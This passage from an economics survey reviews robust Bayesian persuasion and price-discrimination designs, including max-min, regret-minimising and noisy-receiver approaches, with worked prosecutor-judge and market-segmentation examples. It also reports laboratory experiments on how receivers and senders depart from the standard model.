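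Their separation theorem gives a test for which states the designer may leave mixed. If the designer gets less at some belief over a set of states than by revealing the state, the scheme must never leave the receiver unsure among all the states in that set. A judge who thinks guilt unlikely acquits, which gives the prosecutor nothing, so the scheme must always separate the innocent from the guilty. It can leave the two crimes mixed, because no belief about them leads to a shorter average sentence than revealing the crime would.

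In the original prosecutor-judge problem, only full disclosure passes this test. The conviction rate is then 30 percent instead of 60, so complete protection against outside information removes the whole gain from persuasion. Protection against a judge whose prior is off by 0.01 lowers the conviction rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

For buyers, the same definition gives almost the opposite result. Full disclosure leaves them with no surplus, which is the least any segmentation can give them. All segmentations are therefore equally good in the worst case, so the worst-case test rules none of them out, and the designer chooses the one that does best under the conjecture. Dworczak and Pavan conclude that the buyer-optimal segmentation of Bergemann and colleagues is robust. By this definition segments A, B and C are robust too, even though a slightly over-optimistic seller reduces the surplus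 they give buyers from 2/3 to zero.

*Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Hu and Weng, 2021) also studies a receiver with unknown private information. Dworczak and Pavan report that Hu and Weng find full disclosure to be a max-min design if the receiver might know anything, and the classical solution to be robust if the uncertainty is small and local. For the prosecutor, the second result can only refer to a scheme close to the classical one, because the classical scheme leaves the judge exactly indifferent when it recommends conviction, so any outside hint of innocence leads to an acquittal.

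A limit on outside evidence connects the two cases. Suppose the judge may see other evidence, but any such evidence is at least L times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, so it multiplies her odds of guilt by at least L. The prosecutor can ensure that she still convicts after every "guilty" report by lowering the false-report rate from 3/7 to L · 3/7, which gives a conviction rate of 0.3 · (1 + L). This is 57 percent for L = 0.9, 45 percent for L = 0.5 and 30 percent for L = 0, where the scheme becomes full disclosure.

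### Known disagreements, biases and noise

Max-min designs don't require a theory of how the receiver differs from the standard model. A designer who has one can be less cautious.

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses a designer and a receiver who know that their priors differ. The receiver's prior determines which recommendations she follows, and the designer's prior determines how often the designer expects to make them. If the prosecutor believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and knows that the judge believes 40 percent are, the highest usable false-report rate is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The prosecutor then expects to convict 77 percent of defendants. This scheme again leaves the judge indifferent after a guilty report, so she never convicts if her prior is actually 39.9 percent. Knowing about a disagreement helps only as far as the designer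 can measure it, and any remaining uncertainty still calls for a margin.

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) considers receivers who, as Yang and Zhang put it, make mistakes in updating their beliefs. If the receiver's belief is a known function of the correct posterior, the designer can redraw the payoff curve in terms of the correct posterior and find the optimum from the lowest concave curve above it, as in the standard theory. A judge who gives new evidence too little weight, like the one in Pan and colleagues' model, is harder to persuade, but a judge who gives her prior too little weight can be easier to persuade. For example, if she replaces the prior odds of 3/7 with their square root, she accepts a false-report rate of up to about 0.655, and the prosecutor can convict 76 percent of defendants.

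In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2023) study a receiver who chooses between two actions by quantal response, the noisy choice rule in which a higher λ means fewer mistakes. When both actions are equally good for her, she takes each one half the time.

When the designer's payoff depends only on the action, Feng and colleagues prove that a form of censorship is optimal, which pools the states above some cutoff into one signal and reveals every state below it. If the receiver made no mistakes, the designer could just as well pool the low states, since the receiver would refuse in all of them. A noisy receiver sometimes acts when the loss is small, so the designer wants her to know when it is small. For example, suppose λ is 10 and there are two equally likely low states, where the receiver's loss from acting is 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other. She acts 13 percent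 of the time on average if she learns the state, but only 0.7 percent of the time if she knows just the average loss of 0.5.

If the designer doesn't know λ, the censorship scheme that is optimal for a perfectly rational receiver still achieves at least half of what the best scheme for the true λ would. The prosecutor's problem shows why the guarantee is one half. At λ = 10, the classical scheme leaves the judge indifferent after "guilty", so she convicts half of those defendants, or 30 percent of the total. The best scheme for this judge raises her posterior after "guilty" to about 0.62, and she convicts 44 percent of all defendants. As λ grows, the conviction rate under the best scheme approaches 60 percent, while the rate under the classical scheme stays at 30 percent, half as much, because the judge still breaks the tie at random.

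This result doesn't extend to designers whose payoff also depends on the state. For them, Feng and colleagues prove that no scheme guarantees any fixed share of the optimum when λ is completely unknown, even with two states.

### A seller whose valuation is unknown

The designer may not know what the good is worth to the seller, who might be able to sell it to another customer. A seller who values the good at s chooses the price p that maximises (p − s) times the probability of a sale. A higher s makes lost sales less costly and high prices more attractive. In an equal-revenue segment designed for s = 0, any positive s leads the seller to charge the highest price, which leaves buyers with no surplus.

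A max-min design can't help the designer choose between segmentations, because buyers get zero surplus under all of them if the seller's valuation exceeds every buyer's and no trade occurs. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Price Discrimination*, therefore minimise worst-case regret. For a seller with valuation s, regret is U*(s), the highest buyer surplus a designer who knew s could achieve, minus the surplus that buyers actually get.

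Their designer draws a random guess y of the seller's valuation s and uses the optimal segmentation of Bergemann and colleagues for that guess. If y is below s, buyers may get nothing, so regret is at most U*(s). If y is s or higher, buyers get at least U*(y), because a seller with a lower valuation charges no more, so regret is at most U*(s) − U*(y).

Arieli and colleagues choose the density of the guess to be g(y) = −U*′(y)/U*(y), up to the point c at which U* has fallen to U*(0)/e. This is a valid density because its integral is ln(U*(0)/U*(c)) = 1. For any true s up to c, expected regret is at most

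U*(s) − ∫ U*(y) · g(y) dy = U*(s) − [U*(s) − U*(c)] = U*(c) = U*(0)/e,

where the integral runs from s to c. For s above c, U*(s) itself is below U*(0)/e. Worst-case regret is therefore never more than about 37 percent of the optimal buyer surplus at zero valuation. When buyers have only two possible values, no segmentation can achieve a lower bound.

Consider again the market where 49 percent of buyers have value 1 and 51 percent have value 2. Here U*(s) = 0.49 · (1 − s) for s up to 1. If the designer knows an upper limit on the seller's valuation, a refinement of the theorem lowers the regret:

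| Highest possible seller valuation | Worst-case regret, best fixed guess | Worst-case regret, random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0098 | 0.0097 |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.170 |
| No limit | 0.245 | 0.180 |

When the uncertainty is small, the best fixed guess is the upper limit, which amounts to a repair with a margin. Randomising then barely reduces regret, but it reduces regret by more than a quarter when the uncertainty is large.

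With three or more values, the random guess may not be optimal. In the market with values 1, 2 and 3, the bound is 0.245, but Arieli and colleagues used a linear program to compute an approximately optimal segmentation with a regret of 0.165. That segmentation put about a tenth of buyers in segments containing only values 1 and 3, which no guess would produce. The choice among segmentations that are optimal for a given guess matters less. Equal-revenue segments gave a regret of exactly 0.245, and the segments a standard solver happened to find gave 0.229.

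They also simulated markets with 15 possible values, drawing the seller's valuation and the buyer's value from the same lognormal or Pareto distribution. For every parameter they tried, the average loss was well below U*(0)/e. An average over sellers should be lower than a bound for the worst one, so these tests are better evidence of typical performance than of how tight the bound is.

### How an unknown valuation differs from a wrong belief

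In the two-value market, the two problems are equivalent. If a seller has no valuation of its own but wrongly thinks that a fraction ε of value-1 buyers would pay 2, it chooses the same prices as a well-informed seller with s = 2ε. The first row of the table therefore also covers belief errors of up to 0.01.

In larger markets, an unknown valuation is much more restricted in its effects than a belief error. If a higher price loses a share d of sales, a valuation of s makes that price more attractive by exactly s · d. A belief error can favour any price, and can do so differently in each segment. A seller with wrong beliefs also loses revenue by mistake, whereas a seller with an unknown valuation makes no mistake.

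Designers who see exact values can nevertheless base another repair on the formula s · d. The designer computes the optimal segmentation as if the seller valued the good at a small s, although the true valuation is zero. In each segment, a higher price then earns less than the intended one by at least s times the sales it loses. When values are at most 1, a seller who misjudges quantiles by up to ε gives up at most 2ε of revenue. Its price can therefore lose at most 2ε/s of sales, and buyers lose no more surplus than that. Using s instead of the true valuation reduces buyers' surplus by at most a further s. Setting s = √(2ε) keeps the total loss below 2√(2ε), however many values there are.

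In the market with values 1, 2 and 3, a fictitious valuation just above 0.03 protects against belief errors of 0.01, once the designer has merged segments with the same price. Buyers keep a surplus of about 0.656, slightly more than the 0.653 after the tilt.

### Random costs and unknown markets

*The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* replaces the unknown valuation with a production cost that the seller knows and the designer doesn't. The designer does know the distribution of the cost, so it can maximise an expected payoff and doesn't need to optimise for the worst case.

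When the cost is random, segmentation can't always reach the best outcome for buyers or the outcome with the lowest welfare, though it can reach both when the cost is known. Suppose that in the two-value market the cost is 0 or 0.5 with equal chance. A designer who knew the cost could give buyers 0.49 when it is 0 and 0.245 when it is 0.5, an average of 0.3675. A designer who doesn't know the cost can build the cheap segment for a cost of 0, which gives buyers 0.49 half the time and nothing otherwise, or for a cost of 0.5, which always gives them 0.245. Both average 0.245, and no other segmentation does better.

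The achievable region can have a complicated shape, but the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best segmentation for any weighted sum of profit and consumer surplus. The algorithm builds segments in which the seller is indifferent among one range of prices at one cost and another range at a different cost. Because of these ties, the design still relies on the seller having exact beliefs about buyers.

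Tekdir supposes that a policymaker overseeing many markets knows only which values are possible, and asks which combinations of consumer surplus and profit some market and some segmentation could produce. These combinations form a convex polygon. For values 1, 2 and 3, its corners are (0, 1), (5/6, 1), (2/3, 2) and (0, 3), with consumer surplus first. When the three values are equally common, buyers can get at most 2/3 if profit is 4/3, but another market with the same values would give them 7/9 at that profit.

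The seller in Tekdir's model knows the market and prices optimally. Only the outside observer is uncertain, and the result describes possible outcomes without guaranteeing any of them.

| Approach | What the designer doesn't know | Guarantee | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair with a margin | Small errors in the receiver's beliefs or choices | Loss goes to zero as the errors do, under the conditions for robustification | May guarantee nothing when errors are large |
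| Yang and Zhang | Which nearly optimal action the receiver takes | Highest possible guaranteed payoff | More signals; NP-hard with many states and actions |
| Kosterina | The receiver's prior, beyond a minimum for each state | Best payoff against the worst prior | Less persuasion in moderately bad states |
| Dworczak and Pavan | The receiver's outside information | At least the full-disclosure payoff | Halves convictions in the original judge problem |
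| Hu and Weng | The receiver's private information | Full-disclosure payoff in general; close to the classical optimum if uncertainty is small | Up to the whole gain from persuasion |
| Alonso and Câmara | Nothing; the two priors differ but are known | Optimal for those priors | No protection if the designer has the receiver's prior wrong |
| De Clippel and Zhang | Nothing, if the bias in updating is known | Optimal for that bias | No protection if the designer has the bias wrong |
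| Feng and colleagues | How noisy the receiver's choice is | At least half the optimum if the designer's payoff depends only on the action | No guarantee if it also depends on the state |
| Arieli and colleagues | The seller's own valuation | Regret of at most U*(0)/e | Up to 37 percent of the best buyer surplus at zero valuation |
| *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* | The seller's cost, but not its distribution | Highest expected payoff | Relies on exact ties |
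| Tekdir | The market, apart from the possible values | None; gives the limits of what is possible | Doesn't choose a segmentation for a particular market |

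## How far do real receivers depart from the assumed beliefs?

The repairs in the worked examples protect against small errors, such as a judge whose prior is 0.29 instead of 0.3 or a seller who misjudges the chance of a sale by one percentage point. Receivers make much larger errors in laboratory versions of the judge's problem. Most still respond to evidence in the right direction, so persuasion works on them, but it works best with a margin several times wider than the examples needed.

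### How receivers respond near the threshold

The laboratory game replaces the defendant with a ball or card that is red or blue, with blue more likely. The receiver earns money for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns money whenever the receiver guesses red. A receiver who fits the standard model guesses red when the posterior probability of red is above 0.5 and blue when it is below.

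Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, ran six versions of this game with 384 undergraduates. The ball is red with probability 1/3. The sender uses sliders to set how often each colour produces each message, and the receiver sees these settings before guessing the colour. The students play 25 paid rounds, and the computer forms new pairs for each one. In the version closest to the judge's problem, the share of receivers who guess red rises gradually across the whole range of posteriors instead of jumping at 0.5.

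The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) looks more closely at a simpler version with two messages and 70 subjects. Receivers guess red 57 percent of the time when the posterior is above 0.5 and 11 percent of the time when it is below. Some guess blue even when the message makes it almost certain that the ball is red.

Individual receivers are more consistent than these averages suggest. For 89 percent of them, more than four-fifths of their guesses fit a rule of guessing red when the posterior is above a personal threshold and blue otherwise. But the thresholds vary widely. Only a quarter of receivers have a threshold within 5 percentage points of the one that the same data would give for a perfect Bayesian, and only a third are within 10 points. The others demand either too much evidence or too little.

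An error of 10 percentage points is large by the theory's standards. If a correct guess is worth 1, a receiver who guesses red only when the posterior probability of red reaches 0.6 sometimes passes up a guess that is better by almost 0.2. With a prior of 1/3, Chen and Lin's bound then guarantees the sender a red guess only about 7 percent of the time. Revealing the truth to such a receiver would achieve 33 percent, and a scheme designed for a threshold of 0.6 would achieve about 56 percent.

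Receivers do better when the posterior is easier to work out. In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) gave senders two red and three blue cards and had them place each card in its own red or blue envelope. The computer then picked one of the five envelopes, and the receiver, who could see how the sender had filled them all, guessed the color of the card inside. Receivers could find the posterior just by counting cards. In the main run, with 84 subjects and 80 paid rounds, receivers guessed as the theory predicted in 91 percent of rounds.

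The standard theory assumes that receivers in Nguyen's experiment choose red when the two colours are equally likely. Lu (2017) reports that they did so only about 60 percent of the time.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a treatment with one sender, 92 subjects and the judge's prior of 0.3. The sender chose between a detector that always showed the ball's true colour, one that showed nothing, and a noisy one that showed every red ball as red and 20 percent of blue balls as red. A red signal from the noisy detector raises the probability of red from 0.3 to 0.68. Receivers followed that signal 86 percent of the time over all 30 rounds and 83 percent in the last ten. With the accurate detector, they made few mistakes at first and none in the last ten rounds, so practice removed errors only when the evidence was conclusive.

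Part of the reason may be that mistakes near the threshold cost the receiver little. The classical optimum puts the receiver exactly at the threshold, where a mistake costs nothing. In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, a wrong guess costs the receiver an average of 20 cents at a posterior of 0.55, compared with two dollars when the colour is certain.

### Random and systematic errors

A margin makes random mistakes less frequent because the receiver loses more by making them. It may not help with a systematic error, which shifts the receiver's belief in the same direction every time and can be larger than any margin the sender can reasonably offer.

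Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, designed an experiment to detect both kinds. They told 400 online workers how likely each of two urns was and what mix of balls each contained, showed them a ball from one of the urns, and asked which urn it came from. The prior for the first urn was 0.2 for about half the workers and 0.4 for the rest. Tang and Ho chose the contents so that a red ball led to the same posteriors, from 0.2 to 0.9, under both priors. For example, if the first urn is all red, a posterior of 0.5 requires the second urn to be 25 percent red under the 0.2 prior and 67 percent under the 0.4 prior.

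A Bayesian's choice would depend only on the posterior. The workers made a systematic error, because their choices differed between the two priors even when the posterior was the same. Under each prior, the share choosing the first urn also rose with the posterior along an S-shaped curve instead of jumping at 0.5, which is the pattern random errors would produce. A model with both kinds of error predicted new data better than the standard model, even when the standard model allowed for some workers who guessed at random. The squared prediction error was about 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the standard model. The workers earned only three cents per correct answer, so carelessness may account for some of the noise.

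Random errors remove the entire benefit of the classical scheme if they are symmetric. Suppose a receiver who is certain of the colour guesses wrongly with probability e, and one who is indifferent guesses red half the time. With a prior μ below 0.5, revealing the truth produces a red guess with probability

μ · (1 − e) + (1 − μ) · e = μ + (1 − 2μ) · e.

The classical scheme leaves the receiver indifferent with probability 2μ and otherwise certain of blue. It produces a red guess with probability

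2μ · ½ + (1 − 2μ) · e,

which is the same. Against such a receiver, the sender gains from persuasion only by leaving a margin. In Wu and Ye's data, the noisy detector, which leaves a wide margin, leads to a red guess about 39 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the accurate one.

The gain is smaller when receivers are very noisy. Using the quantal response model, Fréchette and colleagues estimated a λ of only about 1.7 for the version closest to the judge's problem. At that λ, the best scheme produces a red guess about 40 percent of the time and the classical scheme about 39 percent. But this calculation treats all variation as randomness within each receiver, while Fréchette and colleagues attribute the gradual response mainly to differences between receivers' thresholds. For a sender who faces many receivers, these differences turn the theory's sudden drop into a slope,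 because a slightly weaker signal loses only some of them, but a sender who faces just one receiver still risks the full drop.

Whether a systematic error hurts the designer depends on its direction. A judge who ignored the base rate and treated guilt and innocence as equally likely would put the probability of guilt at 0.7 after the prosecutor's usual "guilty" report, instead of 0.5. The error is large, but it makes her easier to persuade.

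A seller who made the same mistake could defeat the designer. In the segment where 90.1 percent of buyers value the good at 0.1 and the rest value it at 1, a seller who treated the two types as equally common would expect 0.5 from the high price and 0.1 from the low one. Adding more low-value buyers wouldn't help, because this seller ignores the proportions, so the designer would have to remove every high-value buyer. Cummings and colleagues rule out this error by assuming that the seller knows the mix of types in each segment and averages over it correctly.

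Some departures may not come from mistaken beliefs. In an experiment by Au and Li, senders choose the posteriors directly, so receivers don't have to apply Bayes's rule, but they still respond less to information than the theory predicts. According to Wu and Ye, Au and Li's explanation is that receivers see a sender who reveals little as unkind and punish the sender by ignoring the advice. A more honest scheme could reduce this resentment as well as protect against errors, but a designer who measured only beliefs would underestimate how much honesty was needed.

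The wording of a signal also matters. In the two-message version of Fréchette and colleagues' game, when the posterior was above 0.5, receivers guessed red 62 percent of the time after a message labelled "red" and 38 percent of the time after one labelled "blue". Differences in the strength of the evidence may explain some of this gap, since in their main experiment the label had only a small effect once they controlled for the posterior.

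### Do designers learn to leave a margin?

Many receivers in Nguyen's experiment departed from the assumed beliefs. Under the standard theory, the sender should put both red cards and two of the three blue cards in red envelopes. The receiver then sees a red envelope 80 percent of the time and is indifferent between guessing red and blue. If indifferent receivers guess red 60 percent of the time, the sender wins in 48 percent of rounds. If the sender instead puts only one blue card in a red envelope, the receiver sees a red envelope 60 percent of the time, but the card inside is twice as likely to be red as blue. A receiver who follows the evidence then always guesses red, so the sender wins in 60 percent of rounds. This safer scheme is better unless indifferent receivers guess red at least 75 percent of the time.

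Senders needed feedback to discover this. In a pilot with more schemes and no summary of past results, they chose the best scheme only about a third of the time and hardly improved. In the main run, Nguyen limited them to four schemes and showed them the average payoff each had earned. They again started at about a third, but by the end of the 80 rounds about 70 percent chose the scheme with a margin. Lu reports that about half the senders settled on it, a quarter settled on another scheme and a quarter never settled.

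Fréchette and colleagues gave senders a continuous choice and found them less successful. They score each scheme by the correlation between a perfect Bayesian's guesses and the ball's colour. The classical optimum scores 0.5. Given how receivers actually behaved, the best scheme would have scored 0.60, which corresponds to reporting blue balls as red 37 percent of the time instead of the classical 50 percent. Senders averaged only 0.34, and many sent messages too weak to persuade even a perfect Bayesian.

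One explanation is that some senders don't understand what a binding announcement lets them do. In one version, the announced scheme applied 80 percent of the time, and otherwise the sender could choose the message after seeing the ball. About 30 percent of strategies sent "red" at both stages, whatever the colour. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. Such a sender hasn't reached the point where the receiver is only just willing to follow the message, and would first need to learn to provide useful information.

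Senders also adjusted only partly when receivers became harder to persuade. In another treatment by Fréchette and colleagues, with 72 subjects, a correct guess of red paid 67 cents instead of two dollars, which raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. The researchers measured how much higher the average posterior for red was when the ball was red than when it was blue. In theory, this gap should rise from 0.25 to 0.63, but it rose only from 0.30 to 0.42. Some senders kept using schemes that would have persuaded a receiver with the old threshold.

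Wu and Ye's senders chose the noisy detector 66 percent of the time, and 70 percent in the last ten rounds. The menu included no detector that left receivers indifferent, so we can't tell from this result whether senders would have found the margin on their own. Tang and Ho set the schemes themselves, so their experiment tests only receivers. With a prior of 0.4, the scheme that worked best for the sender produced a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7.

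The table compares the classical optimum with the schemes that did best in each experiment. The margins are calculated assuming that a correct guess is worth 1.

| Experiment | Prior | Best posterior after the persuasive signal | Margin | Frequency of that signal | Frequency under the classical optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchette and colleagues | 0.33 | About 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
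| Nguyen | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Wu and Ye | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Tang and Ho | 0.40 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.80 |

The senders in Nguyen and in Wu and Ye had only a few schemes to choose from, so a smaller margin might have worked better in those studies. Even so, the smallest margin in the table is about six times the margin of 0.024 that protects the prosecutor against a judge with a prior of 0.29.

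Results about small errors don't apply to errors this large. In all four experiments, Chen and Lin's bound would guarantee the sender less than full disclosure does, even if receivers never made a mistake larger than the margins in the table. Their formula for noisy receivers is no more useful, because with a λ of 1.7 it allows mistakes of about 0.7 and also arbitrary actions almost 60 percent of the time. A designer would have to choose the margin from data on how receivers respond, as Tang and Ho do.

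### What the experiments imply for sellers

None of these four experiments tests a robustified segmentation on real sellers. Their receivers guess colours rather than set prices, so the results can't provide a value for ε_S, the limit on the seller's error.

Comparing a seller's prices with the best ones is not enough to measure ε_S, because ε_S is a limit on lost revenue, and the same price gap can cost very different amounts. In the market with evenly spread values, for example, a price 20 percent too high cost the seller only 4 percent of revenue.

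Sellers may also avoid the monopoly price for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. A seller who keeps prices low out of fairness does buyers no harm. But one who finds it costly to change prices, or fears complaints about charging customers different amounts, may post a single price everywhere, even if the segmentation has enough margin for belief errors. In the three-value market, charging 2 everywhere earns as much as the intended prices under the original segmentation, and only about 1 percent less after the repair for belief errors of 0.01. A seller willing to give up more than that to avoid separate prices charges everyone 2, and buyers get a surplus of 0.33 instead of 0.65.

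Experience may correct a seller's beliefs, but only if the wrong price costs enough for the seller to notice. In the segment with values of 0.1 and 1, the revenues from the two prices differ by only 0.001 per buyer. The seller would need to try the high price on about 90,000 buyers to reduce the standard error of its average revenue to the size of this difference. After the repair with a tilt weight of 0.025, the difference is about 0.0035, and the seller would need about 7,000 buyers to reduce the standard error to that size.
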